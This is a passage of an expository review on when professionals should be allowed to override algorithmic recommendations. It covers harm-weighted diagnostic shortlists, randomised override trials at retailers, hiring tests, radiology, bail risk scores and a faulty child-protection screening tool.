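A separate limit on harm can rule out a shortlist that rescues many more patients than it harms. Such a limit makes most sense if a harmed patient should count for more than a rescued one.

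Richens and colleagues argue that harm deserves extra weight. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way 80 per cent survive, but the second treatment kills 10 per cent of patients who would have recovered without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer the first. Under their proposed rule, a decision-maker accepts one unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit, where λ measures their aversion to harm.

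In that example the extra weight only breaks a tie, because both treatments save the same number of people. The choice is harder with a shortlist, since avoiding harm may mean accepting fewer right diagnoses. In the invented trial, the list raised the number of right diagnoses from 76 to 88, but the trial can't show how many patients the list harmed. If it harmed three, it must have rescued 15, and if it harmed ten, it must have rescued 22. Someone who gives a harmed patient three times the weight of a rescued one should adopt the list in the first case, where the harm counts as 9 against 15 rescues, and reject it in the second, where the harm counts as 30 against 22.

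Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022) show in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* that this difficulty is general: once harm gets extra weight, data no longer determine how good a policy is on average. They instead look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to an alternative.

Critics object to the extra weight itself. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) points out that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen this way will generally lead to more deaths. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses Gelman and Mikhaeil's version of the objection, in which a player of Russian roulette must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, switching to the safer gun saves a player who would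 have died with probability 6/42 and kills one who would have survived with probability 5/42. Anyone who gives a life saved half the weight of a life lost will therefore choose the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues reply that such preferences are consistent as long as they cover both what happened and what would have happened under the other options. They also apply the same numbers to a court, where cash bail prevents the rearrest of 14 per cent of defendants but causes the rearrest of another 12 per cent. A judge who does not require cash bail there seems reasonable. But much of the case against cash bail is that it burdens people and may keep them in jail, which a judge could count as an ordinary harm without comparing individual outcomes.

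Diagnosis seems closer to the roulette example. If all mistakes are equally serious, a patient who doesn't know whether the list would harm or rescue her has good reason to want whichever system gives more correct diagnoses. But some mistakes are often more serious than others, and Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez acknowledge that their definition treats all wrong answers alike. A list that prevented many trivial mistakes but caused a few fatal ones would do more harm than good, because fatal mistakes are so much more serious, whoever causes them. Some people will still hold a hospital more responsible for mistakes its own list causes. That is a moral reason to give those mistakes extra weight, but not a reason to expect better outcomes from doing so.

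### What to compare the shortlist with

All these figures compare an expert using the shortlist with an expert who has no help. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) stresses that whether an event counts as harm depends heavily on the default chosen for comparison. Richens and colleagues give the example of Alice, who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs. She hasn't harmed him if she is just an acquaintance, but she has if she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them.

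For a hospital, the sensible baseline is what it would do without the shortlist. If its clinicians already see the model's top diagnosis and can override it, the baseline is how they perform with that advice. Some patients whom an unaided clinician would have diagnosed correctly might have been misdiagnosed with the advice too, in which case the shortlist didn't make them worse off. If the alternative is a lenient shortlist, the harm from removing the "Other" button is the set of cases the clinician would have got right with the button but gets wrong without it.

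If the hospital would otherwise automate the decision, a list does harm when the model was right and the clinician chose wrongly from the list. A one-option list then does no harm, because it gives the same result as automation. If the clinician would otherwise decide unaided, and counterfactual monotonicity holds, a one-option list does more harm than any longer list. A designer therefore needs to choose the comparison before setting a limit on harm.

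Unaided expert decisions are still a convenient baseline, since hospitals have records of them from before they introduced a system. But those records will age, and after years of choosing from lists, clinicians may have become better or worse at diagnosing alone. The comparison is even harder if a system responds several times during one case. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) notes that the system's earlier suggestions then influence what the person does next, and it lets the user define what counts as harm.

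### Harm that falls on one group

A limit on average harm can hide a badly affected group, just as average coverage can. If a list harms 9 of 900 patients in one group and 21 of 100 in another, average harm is only 3 per cent. The hospital can set a separate limit for each group, but by the formula above, a 1 per cent limit requires at least 99 past cases from each group.

Making lists equally likely to contain the right answer for every group, known as equalising coverage, may not make them equally helpful. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports randomised trials in which 600 Prolific participants identified people's occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from recorded speech. Some had no help, while others saw lists but could still choose any answer. In the photograph task, ordinary conformal lists multiplied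 the odds of a right answer by 1.34 for younger people's pictures and 1.08 for older people's. With coverage equalised across age groups, the figures were 1.37 and 0.91. The apparent harm to the older group was not statistically significant, but equalising coverage widened the gap between groups in all three tasks.

The likely reason is that the groups the model found harder needed longer lists to reach equal coverage, and people do worse with longer lists. Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising the average list length instead. That advice may not suit strict shortlists, because their participants could answer outside the list when it omitted the correct option. Someone restricted to the list can't, so a group with low coverage would suffer more.

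Patients like the one who waded through floodwater are especially hard to protect. The hospital can't set a separate limit for them, because nothing in the record identifies them.

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could help. The expert names the answers she considers plausible, and the model then removes some and adds others. It uses one probability cut-off for answers the expert named and another for the rest. For example, it might keep leptospirosis at a probability of 0.06 because a clinician named it, but require 0.20 for a disease she didn't name. The designer sets a limit on how often the model may remove a right answer that the expert had named.

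In tests on images, numerical forecasts and medical text, the combined lists contained the right answer more often, had fewer options, or both, than lists from the human or the AI alone. The limit on removals holds only on average, so the model could still reject the clinician's suggestion in a case where she knows best. The limit also applies only to the list, so she can still pick the wrong diagnosis from a list that contains the right one.

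## Trials in which firms blocked their staff's overrides

A few firms have run trials in which staff overrode the model as usual, and the firms then randomly chose which overrides took effect. A retailer that sells the same part in hundreds of stores can compare its buyer's decisions with its model's by following the buyer in some stores and the model in others, but a hospital can't try both the clinician's diagnosis and the model's on one patient.

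These trials are probably the strongest evidence on how well professionals override models. The staff were doing their own jobs, with whatever private information the job gave them, and the firms measured the results in profit. The trials compare overrides that took effect with similar overrides that the firm discarded, which directly tests whether staff do better than the model in the cases they override. Comparing overridden products with the rest would be misleading, because staff tend to override the cases that look unusual to them.

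### Car parts that buyers wanted to keep

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied an American retailer of replacement car parts. Its customers rarely wait for a back order, so profit depends on predicting which parts each store will sell. The retailer had built a tool that forecast demand from local car registrations, weather and sales histories, and flagged products to remove from particular stores. The retailer's buyers rejected more than half of these removals, according to *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an account from Kushwaha's university, George Mason.

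For 12 months, the retailer randomly chose, for each product, the stores where the buyers' overrides would stand and the stores where it would follow the tool. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, but the main estimates are based on about 4,400 that the tool recommended removing from at least 30 stores.

Profitability was 5.77 per cent lower overall where overrides took effect than where they were blocked, but for new products the overrides raised it by more than 23 per cent. The losses came from parts with mature or declining sales, which made up the vast majority. The evidence for the gain on new products is also statistically stronger, since the overall loss was significant only at the 10 per cent level in several of the researchers' robustness checks.

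The difference probably comes from what buyers learn from suppliers. A new part has no sales history for the tool to use. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from manufacturers such as Bosch, so the manufacturers know which parts are in demand before the retailer has sold many. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers and suppliers talk about this all the time. Once a part has sold for a few years, its sales history probably contains most of what a supplier could add.

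This suggests letting buyers override the tool for new products only. Suppose new products account for 5 per cent of the profit at stake. Allowing every override costs the retailer 5.77 per cent, but allowing only those on new products would gain it about 1.2 per cent (5 per cent of 23 per cent). The retailer knows how old each product is, so it could apply this rule without judging individual overrides.

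The trial tested only one kind of override, in which buyers refused to remove products that the tool had proposed removing. A buyer who just disliked dropping products, like the one in delegation theory who hates empty shelves, would have caused similar losses on old parts. The results don't show whether the buyers are good at spotting products that the tool should have removed but didn't.

### Discounts at Zalando

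*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two trials at Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer. Each week, Zalando's algorithm forecasts demand for each product in each country at 15 possible discounts, then picks a discount between 0 and 70 per cent. Category managers, who each manage part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the algorithm, but only to lower the price. They choose one discount for all countries, whereas the algorithm prices each country separately. Their overrides affected about 7 per cent of daily prices, and sales at those prices accounted for 15 per cent of revenue and 7 per cent of profit.

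To limit the commercial risk, the first trial included only the overrides that the firm expected to do worst. For each override, the firm's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. The researchers ranked the overrides by the difference and took the bottom half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. They then grouped similar products so that fewer shoppers would switch between a blocked product and a discounted alternative. They blocked the overrides in a random half of the groups. The trial lasted 15 days, and the managers didn't know about it.

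Blocking these overrides raised prices by about 30 per cent and cut the number of items sold by 65 per cent, but profit on those products rose by 237 per cent.

Such a large percentage is possible because the managers' discounts had left so little profit. Suppose a shirt costs Zalando €20. At the manager's price of €20.70, the firm sells 100 shirts and makes €70. At €26.90, it sells only 35 but makes about €240. Margins on the real products were at least this thin. When the researchers split the products into two halves by predicted quality, one half lost money on average at the managers' prices.

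Fifteen days is also a short time to judge a discount. Managers often cut prices to clear stock that isn't selling, and blocking the cuts left Zalando with many items it would otherwise have sold. If it later had to discount them more heavily, the trial overstated the gain.

The second trial covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. For 13 days, Zalando blocked every override in a random half of the product groups, whatever the predicted quality. Among products that had an override, blocking it raised prices by about 14 per cent and cut sales by 39 per cent. The effect on profit depended on how good the firm had expected the override to be:

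| Overrides blocked | Change in profit on those products | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −12.7% | −29% to +4% |
| Better half by prediction | −32.1% | −54% to −11% |
| Worse half by prediction | +10.5% | −9% to +30% |

The overall change was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval included a sizeable loss. Blocking the better half of the overrides cut profit by about a third, so those overrides had clearly been raising it.

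The bottom row fits poorly with the first trial's result. The worse half of the second trial's overrides corresponds to the first trial's whole sample, yet blocking them raised profit by only 10.5 per cent, and perhaps not at all. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the second trial's lower statistical power for these products. That may explain why the result isn't significant, but not why even the top of the interval is so far below the first trial's 237 per cent. The 237 per cent figure shows that some discounts had wiped out nearly all the profit on a product, but it is a poor guide to what a firm would usually gain by blocking bad overrides.

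### Using the algorithm's forecasts to sort overrides

The algorithm's own forecasts can identify good overrides because Zalando's algorithm does not always choose the price with the highest predicted profit. If it did, every override would lower the predicted profit. The algorithm has to meet a revenue target, and safety limits prevent it from changing a price too much in one week or discounting too deeply. A manager can go beyond those limits.

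Huelden and colleagues believe this explains their results. The best overrides occur when a manager sees a reason for an unusually deep discount and the forecasts also indicate that it would pay off. Relying on either the manager or the algorithm alone would have been unsafe, since the limits exist because forecasts can be badly wrong about unusual prices. The worst overrides include blanket discounts that make sense in one country but lose money in others. In both trials, blocking overrides made the price of the same product vary more between countries.

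The rule can't account for private information, which is the same problem as in the broken-leg case. If a manager has noticed a fashion that the sales data don't yet reflect, the forecasts will undervalue her discount, and the system may block it. At the car-parts retailer, where the buyers' useful knowledge was missing from the data, a rule like Zalando's might have blocked many of the overrides that raised profit. A rule based on the age of the product would have let them through. The better rule for a firm therefore depends on whether its staff's good overrides come mainly from knowing facts the model lacks or from being free to go beyond the model's limits.

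Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando, and the rule they recommend relies on software the company already had. But they found that blocking every override brought no gain, which doesn't obviously make the company's algorithm look good.

A permanent rule could also have different effects from a secret trial. The managers in the first trial believed that the discounts they proposed would take effect. If they knew the system might discard their work, they could put less effort into it, which is the problem Ball and Gao analyse in theory. They could also learn which prices the system lets through and propose those.

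### Recruiters who hired against a test

In hiring, the best-known evidence comes from a study of firms that did not block overrides. Hoffman and colleagues followed 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms paid for weeks of training, but half the workers whose jobs had ended had left within 99 days, so retention mattered a great deal. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring managers saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred.

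Testing made new workers stay just over 25 per cent longer, or about 14 per cent longer if the estimate uses only jobs that had already ended. The firms had introduced the test in different places at different times, so the researchers could compare locations before and after its introduction.

They then looked at how often each manager hired against the ratings. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. Suppose a manager has four green applicants, three yellow and three red, and hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two exceptions. The most the manager could have made is 21, by hiring the three reds ahead of seven better-rated applicants each, so the exception rate is 2/21, or about 10 per cent. The average in the study was 22 per cent.

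Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15 per cent longer if all of a firm's managers had an exception rate at the 10th percentile rather than the 90th. If managers had made exceptions only because they knew something extra about an applicant, those who made more should have hired better. The researchers conclude that bias or mistaken judgement also played a part.

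This evidence is observational because every manager had the same freedom to make exceptions, and use of that freedom was not randomly assigned. Managers who made many exceptions may have faced weaker green applicants. The data also don't include job offers, so a yellow applicant hired after all the green applicants turned the job down counts as an exception. The researchers compared managers at the same location who had similar pools of applicants, and the result held when they used only pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies.

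They also roughly estimated the effect of blocking overrides by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellow, a difference too small to be sure of. Compared with reds who had been chosen over them, greens stayed 14 per cent longer and yellows 12 per cent longer. The exceptions did not seem to bring in faster workers either, judging by output per hour, which was available for about a quarter of those hired.

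These results don't show that the firms should have hired strictly by the test. The main comparison is between managers who made many exceptions and managers who made few, and those few exceptions may have been good ones. The results are at least as consistent with limiting exceptions, as Frankel's minimum average score does, as with banning them. These managers also seldom supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. A manager who works with her recruits every day might learn to make better exceptions.

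### When people improved on the model

A later trial in car parts gave the opposite overall result from the first. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) studied an inventory algorithm at a chain of spare-parts shops. For some products but not others, the chain's buyers could change the demand forecast that went into the algorithm. Profit was 4.92 per cent higher with the buyers' changes.

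The trial involved 24 buyers and 17,476 products. About 97 per cent of the gain came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before, and the changes lost money on some less profitable products. Yet the buyers changed the forecasts for roughly four in five established products, however much the products earned. As in the first trial, the buyers were especially useful on new products. Their changes cut the average squared forecast error for those by about 60 per cent but made almost no difference to the error for established ones.

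Kesavan and colleagues also show what it takes for changes to a forecast to reduce its error. Let ε be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus the true demand, and let η be the buyer's change. Leaving aside any constant bias, the change alters the variance of the error by

var(η) + 2 × cov(ε, η).

The first term is always positive, because changing forecasts by varying amounts adds variation. The second is negative if buyers tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes help only if the second term outweighs the first. In the trial, the terms were 2,361 and −4,130, so the buyers reduced the variance by about 1,768. A buyer with private information can still fail to reduce the variance if her changes are too large or too erratic.

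The two trials' results may differ because the buyers controlled different things. In the first, they decided whether a product stayed in the store, so any reluctance to drop it directly affected the result. In the second, they changed only the forecast, and the algorithm still worked out how much to stock. The first trial also covered only products that the tool had marked for removal, where such reluctance does the most damage. If this explanation is right, firms may do better to let experts correct a model's inputs than to let them overrule its decision, but neither trial tested that directly.

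Evidence from other firms also suggests that people help most where data are scarce. *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* tested models that had learned each salesperson's pricing habits at an aluminium retailer. Showing salespeople their model's price raised profit by up to 10 per cent on the quotes concerned, according to the related thesis *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*. The thesis also estimates that the most profitable policy would follow the model most of the time and leave uncommon products and unfamiliar clients to the salesperson. That estimate comes from simulations on the firm's data, so it is weaker evidence than the trial.

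Everyday forecasting records, which involve no random assignment, show mixed results. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, by Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that staff's adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. Raising a forecast was more likely to make it worse, while lowering it usually helped, particularly when the cut was large. A firm might therefore restrict upward changes more tightly than downward ones.

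The most favourable recent result for a free override comes from a classroom game. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants, who were not professional buyers, repeatedly order stock of a single product. A standard inventory formula recommended each order, and in some versions a language model could revise the recommendation and explain why. Scores are profit as a share of what a player could earn by meeting all demand with no leftover stock.

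| Who sets the order | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| Person, advised by both | 0.534 |
| Language model, with a person's guidance every four turns | 0.464 |

People who saw both recommendations and had the final say did better than the language model working alone, but people who could only send it occasional guidance did not. Letting people advise but not decide thus seems to have lost most of what they could contribute.

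The records of play show participants correcting for things the language model had overlooked. In one of the three games, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock on its way. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and participants compensated by ordering more. In another game, which involved a blazer, participants ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. They had no private information in the strict sense, since the model could see the same sales and product descriptions.

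A better model would miss less. The paper's other tests used small, fast models such as Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models now outperform. In the blazer game, where the language model was already strong, people who had its help did no better on average than the model alone or a person with only the formula, whichever did better.

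## What clinicians, judges and caseworkers do when they may override

Some retailers have blocked their staff's overrides, but researchers have almost never stopped doctors, judges or caseworkers from overriding. Studies of these professions therefore show how well people use discretion and give only indirect evidence about restricting it. Several also estimate how the model would have done alone, which gives some idea of what automation would achieve. Almost no one has tested strict shortlists in these fields.

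### Radiologists and chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. For each patient, the radiologists estimated the probability that a condition was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

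The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, usually at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.

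Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI and a typical radiologist would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18 per cent closer to the AI's, but they did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent. So the radiologists had useful private information and a good model, but combined the two badly.

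In the average, gains and losses cancel out. The AI's help improved readings when it was confident that a condition was absent, and made them worse when its estimated probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure, and harmed those who had been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds. It uses odds, so a probability of 20 per cent becomes odds of 1 to 4. In simplified form,

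log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds before).

The AI's evidence is measured by how many times more likely its output is if the patient has the condition than if not. A radiologist who combined this evidence perfectly with her own reading would give full weight to both (b = 1 for the AI's evidence and d = 1 for her own reading), and would count only the AI evidence that she did not already have from her reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own view.

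Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 per cent, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 50 per cent. With the estimated weights, she raises it to about 30 per cent.

The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's output as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. This is the correlation neglect that Amin and colleagues analyse in theory, and it can explain why the AI's help made some readings worse. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain that, because a radiologist who moves too short a distance in the right direction still improves. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray leads a radiologist to put the chance at 50 per cent. The AI gives 30 per cent. Because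 that is three times the usual rate, she treats it as support and raises her estimate. But the AI's lower figure already takes the same shadow into account, which may be a reason to lower her estimate instead.

The researchers grouped the readings by how this second mistake would affect them. Error is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which is coded as 0 or 1. The average error was about 0.22.

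| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most patients should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. In their calculation for one common finding, a cloudy area in the lung, a radiologist's reading costs about $10. If missing the condition costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If missing it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Agarwal and Moehring's results on fact-checking also supported dividing the cases, but people there did best when they saw the AI's prediction.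 In radiology, seeing the prediction made radiologists' decisions worse in the uncertain cases, which are the ones radiologists would receive.

This supports restricting overrides, but not banning them altogether. Following the AI in every case would discard what radiologists learn from clinical history, and they did better than the AI when it was uncertain. The case for allowing overrides may be weaker now, because the AI in the experiment dates from 2019 and could read only images. If a model also read the notes and laboratory results, radiologists would have less information that it lacked.

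AI help improved the performance of 48 per cent of the radiologists, but experience and unaided accuracy did not reliably predict which ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more. A hospital that wanted to let only its best users of AI override it could measure how realistic each radiologist's view is, although nobody has tested this as a way of deciding who may override.

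### Overrides in a working hospital

The radiologists in the experiment knew that their answers would not affect patients' care. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover more than 100,000 scans.

Radiologists using a tool that flags clots agreed with it 97 per cent of the time when it found none and 84 per cent of the time when it flagged one. They rejected 30 per cent of its flags at first, but only 12 per cent by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of the flags, while others accepted nearly all.

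The fall from 30 to 12 per cent could mean that radiologists had learned when the tool was right, or that they were checking it less carefully. Agreement rates can't separate these explanations. Patient mortality did not change after the tool arrived, which is mildly reassuring, but many things besides how a scan is read affect whether a patient dies, and the hospital introduced the tool in stages rather than at random.

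The decline suggests that a strict rule would change fewer decisions over time, because radiologists were already following most of the flags. The variation between colleagues is harder to defend, because a patient's diagnosis may depend on who is on duty if one radiologist rejects half the flags and another almost none. A hospital could reduce that variation by asking a second radiologist to review rejected flags, without forcing anyone to accept them.

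### A list of skin conditions

Clot diagnosis and the X-ray experiment both involved yes-or-no questions, so a strict shortlist would either automate the decision by listing one answer or restrict nothing by listing both. Skin disease is a better test of strict shortlists because the clinician has many conditions to choose from.

Way, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis*, studied primary care physicians and nurse practitioners, who see most skin complaints before a dermatologist does. The tool, described in Google's *Interpreting skin conditions with AI*, used photographs and medical history to list matching conditions. Forty clinicians diagnosed past cases from a telemedicine service and recommended next steps such as a biopsy or a referral. They made the diagnoses themselves, with the list as advice.

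With the list, the physicians' agreement with a panel of dermatologists rose from 48 to 58 per cent, and the nurse practitioners' from 46 to 58 per cent. These are large gains compared with the X-ray experiment, where the AI's help made no difference on average. The clinicians in the skin study were working outside their specialty, so they had more to gain from the model and less expertise to second-guess it.

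The model alone may have done even better. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* tested the system behind the tool on 963 other cases, and the system's first answer was right in 66 per cent. Unaided primary care physicians were right in 44 per cent of those cases, slightly less than the unaided physicians in the later study, so the later cases do not seem to have been harder. The comparison is rough because the patients and the dermatologists who judged the answers were different, but it suggests that clinicians with the list often did not choose the first suggestion when it was correct.

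A strict shortlist might have prevented some of those mistakes, but it could include only conditions the model covers. The system's main output distinguishes 26 common conditions, which account for about 80 per cent of skin cases in primary care. A list drawn only from those 26 would therefore omit the right diagnosis in roughly one case in five, however well the model ranked them. A secondary output covers 419 conditions, so a list drawn from it could include the right diagnosis more often. Without an "Other" button, a designer would need this longer list and would still have to check how well the model recognises the rarest conditions on it.

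### Bail judges who disagree with a risk score

When a judge overrides an algorithm, it is usually impossible to find out which was right. If the judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, for example, nobody learns whether the defendant would have returned to court.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

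A judge may override the algorithm because she prefers to release more people, in which case a higher number of offences would reflect her preference rather than poor judgement. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores.

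Some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all the defendants with low scores. For each judge, the researchers plotted the low-scoring defendants' misconduct rate against the share released. They then extended the line to 100 per cent to estimate the misconduct rate if every low-scoring defendant had been released. They repeated this for different cut-offs to cover all the judges' release rates.

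On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. About 69 per cent did worse than if they had released defendants at random, though this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

The results also give a rough estimate of what a ban on overrides would do, and none of the other court studies comes closer to measuring this. The algorithm recommended release in about 84 per cent of cases, and the judges released 83 per cent of defendants, so following it every time would hardly have changed the number of people in jail. The estimated misconduct rate among the defendants it would have released is 13.8 per cent, compared with 15.9 per cent among those the judges did release.

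Other aims don't seem to explain why the judges did worse than the algorithm. The law in this city required them to consider only the risk of misconduct. They may have cared more about violent crime than missed hearings, but 91 per cent still did worse than the algorithm when Angelova and colleagues weighted offences by their cost to society. A concern for racial fairness doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities among defendants with the same risk of misconduct.

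### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. Years of experience, a law degree, political party and sex did not predict a judge's performance. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but that finding is fragile because there were only 62 judges.

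The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used private information. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each judge's decisions from the data available to the original one. The weaker judges did worse than these predictions, while the better judges did better, so whatever else the better judges considered was helping them. The better group here excludes only judges who were very likely to be worse than the original algorithm, so it is larger than the 10 per cent who beat it.

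The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither was a strong sign of risk. In a survey, these judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

The weaker judges also seem to have reacted more to recent events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while awaiting trial, their release rate was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, though such a case provides almost no information about the next defendant. The better judges' release rate barely changed. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference between the two groups could be smaller than it looks.

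The weaker judges also imposed money bail 9.9 percentage points more often than other judges on defendants with the same score, although the pretrial report had no information about what those defendants could afford. The study counts a defendant who can't pay as detained, so some of the weaker judges' poor results may reflect which defendants had money rather than which ones the judge thought dangerous. If so, limiting money bail might achieve part of what a ban on overrides would, while restricting judges much less.

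Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but even with three and a half years of data, the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify the good ones reliably. A court that tried to let only the best judges override would therefore bind some good judges and let some bad ones override.

The setting probably also made discretion look worse than it would elsewhere. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant nothing. They had little chance to discover relevant facts that the algorithm didn't take into account. But the algorithm was a simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95 per cent when they were compared with a more sophisticated algorithm.

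Even where judges keep full discretion, a recommendation can change what they do. Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that the recommendations changed decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same. Albright suggests that judges feel safer being lenient when they can share the blame for a mistake. But in a randomised trial cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), giving judges a pretrial risk assessment hardly changed their decisions or the defendants' later behaviour.

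### When the score itself was wrong

The bail study tests whether people improve on a model that works as intended. A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania's software let researchers study what people do when a model malfunctions.

Call screeners at the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with child welfare, the courts and other public services. If the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the screener can close the case without an investigation only with a supervisor's approval.

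De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when some of the tool's inputs were wrong. Database queries returned zero for facts that were in the records, so the software calculated some scores without parts of the family's history. The county later found the fault, and the researchers could recalculate the scores the screeners should have seen. Most of the displayed scores were the same as the correct ones or close to them.

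The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. A screener who saw a long history of earlier reports next to a low score had reason to doubt the score.

This does not prove that the screeners noticed anything wrong with the tool. A screener who never looked at the score would also disagree more often with wrong scores than with right ones, as long as her judgement had some connection with the real risk. But the screeners' decisions changed after they got the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. Whether they spotted the errors or just gave weight to other evidence hardly matters for the choice between discretion and restriction, because in both cases their freedom to disagree kept some of the errors out of the decisions.

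De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the displayed scores against the recalculated ones, not against what later happened to the children. The study therefore shows that overrides moved decisions towards what a working tool would have recommended, but not how many children were better off or whether the screeners' other overrides did more harm than these did good.

It is still the best evidence that overrides can protect against a broken model, and a strict rule would remove that protection. A strict shortlist would have the same weakness, because a database that started returning zeros would undermine the shortlist's coverage guarantee without any warning on the screen. A hospital could keep checking its lists against confirmed diagnoses, but confirmation may take weeks. If clinicians can override, a sudden rise in overrides might reveal the problem sooner.

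People overseeing an algorithm don't always catch its faults. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which they were less likely to intervene when the algorithm's recommendations were least accurate. The call screeners may have done better because they had independent information and were used to weighing it, while a supervisor who sees only the model's output has nothing to compare it with.

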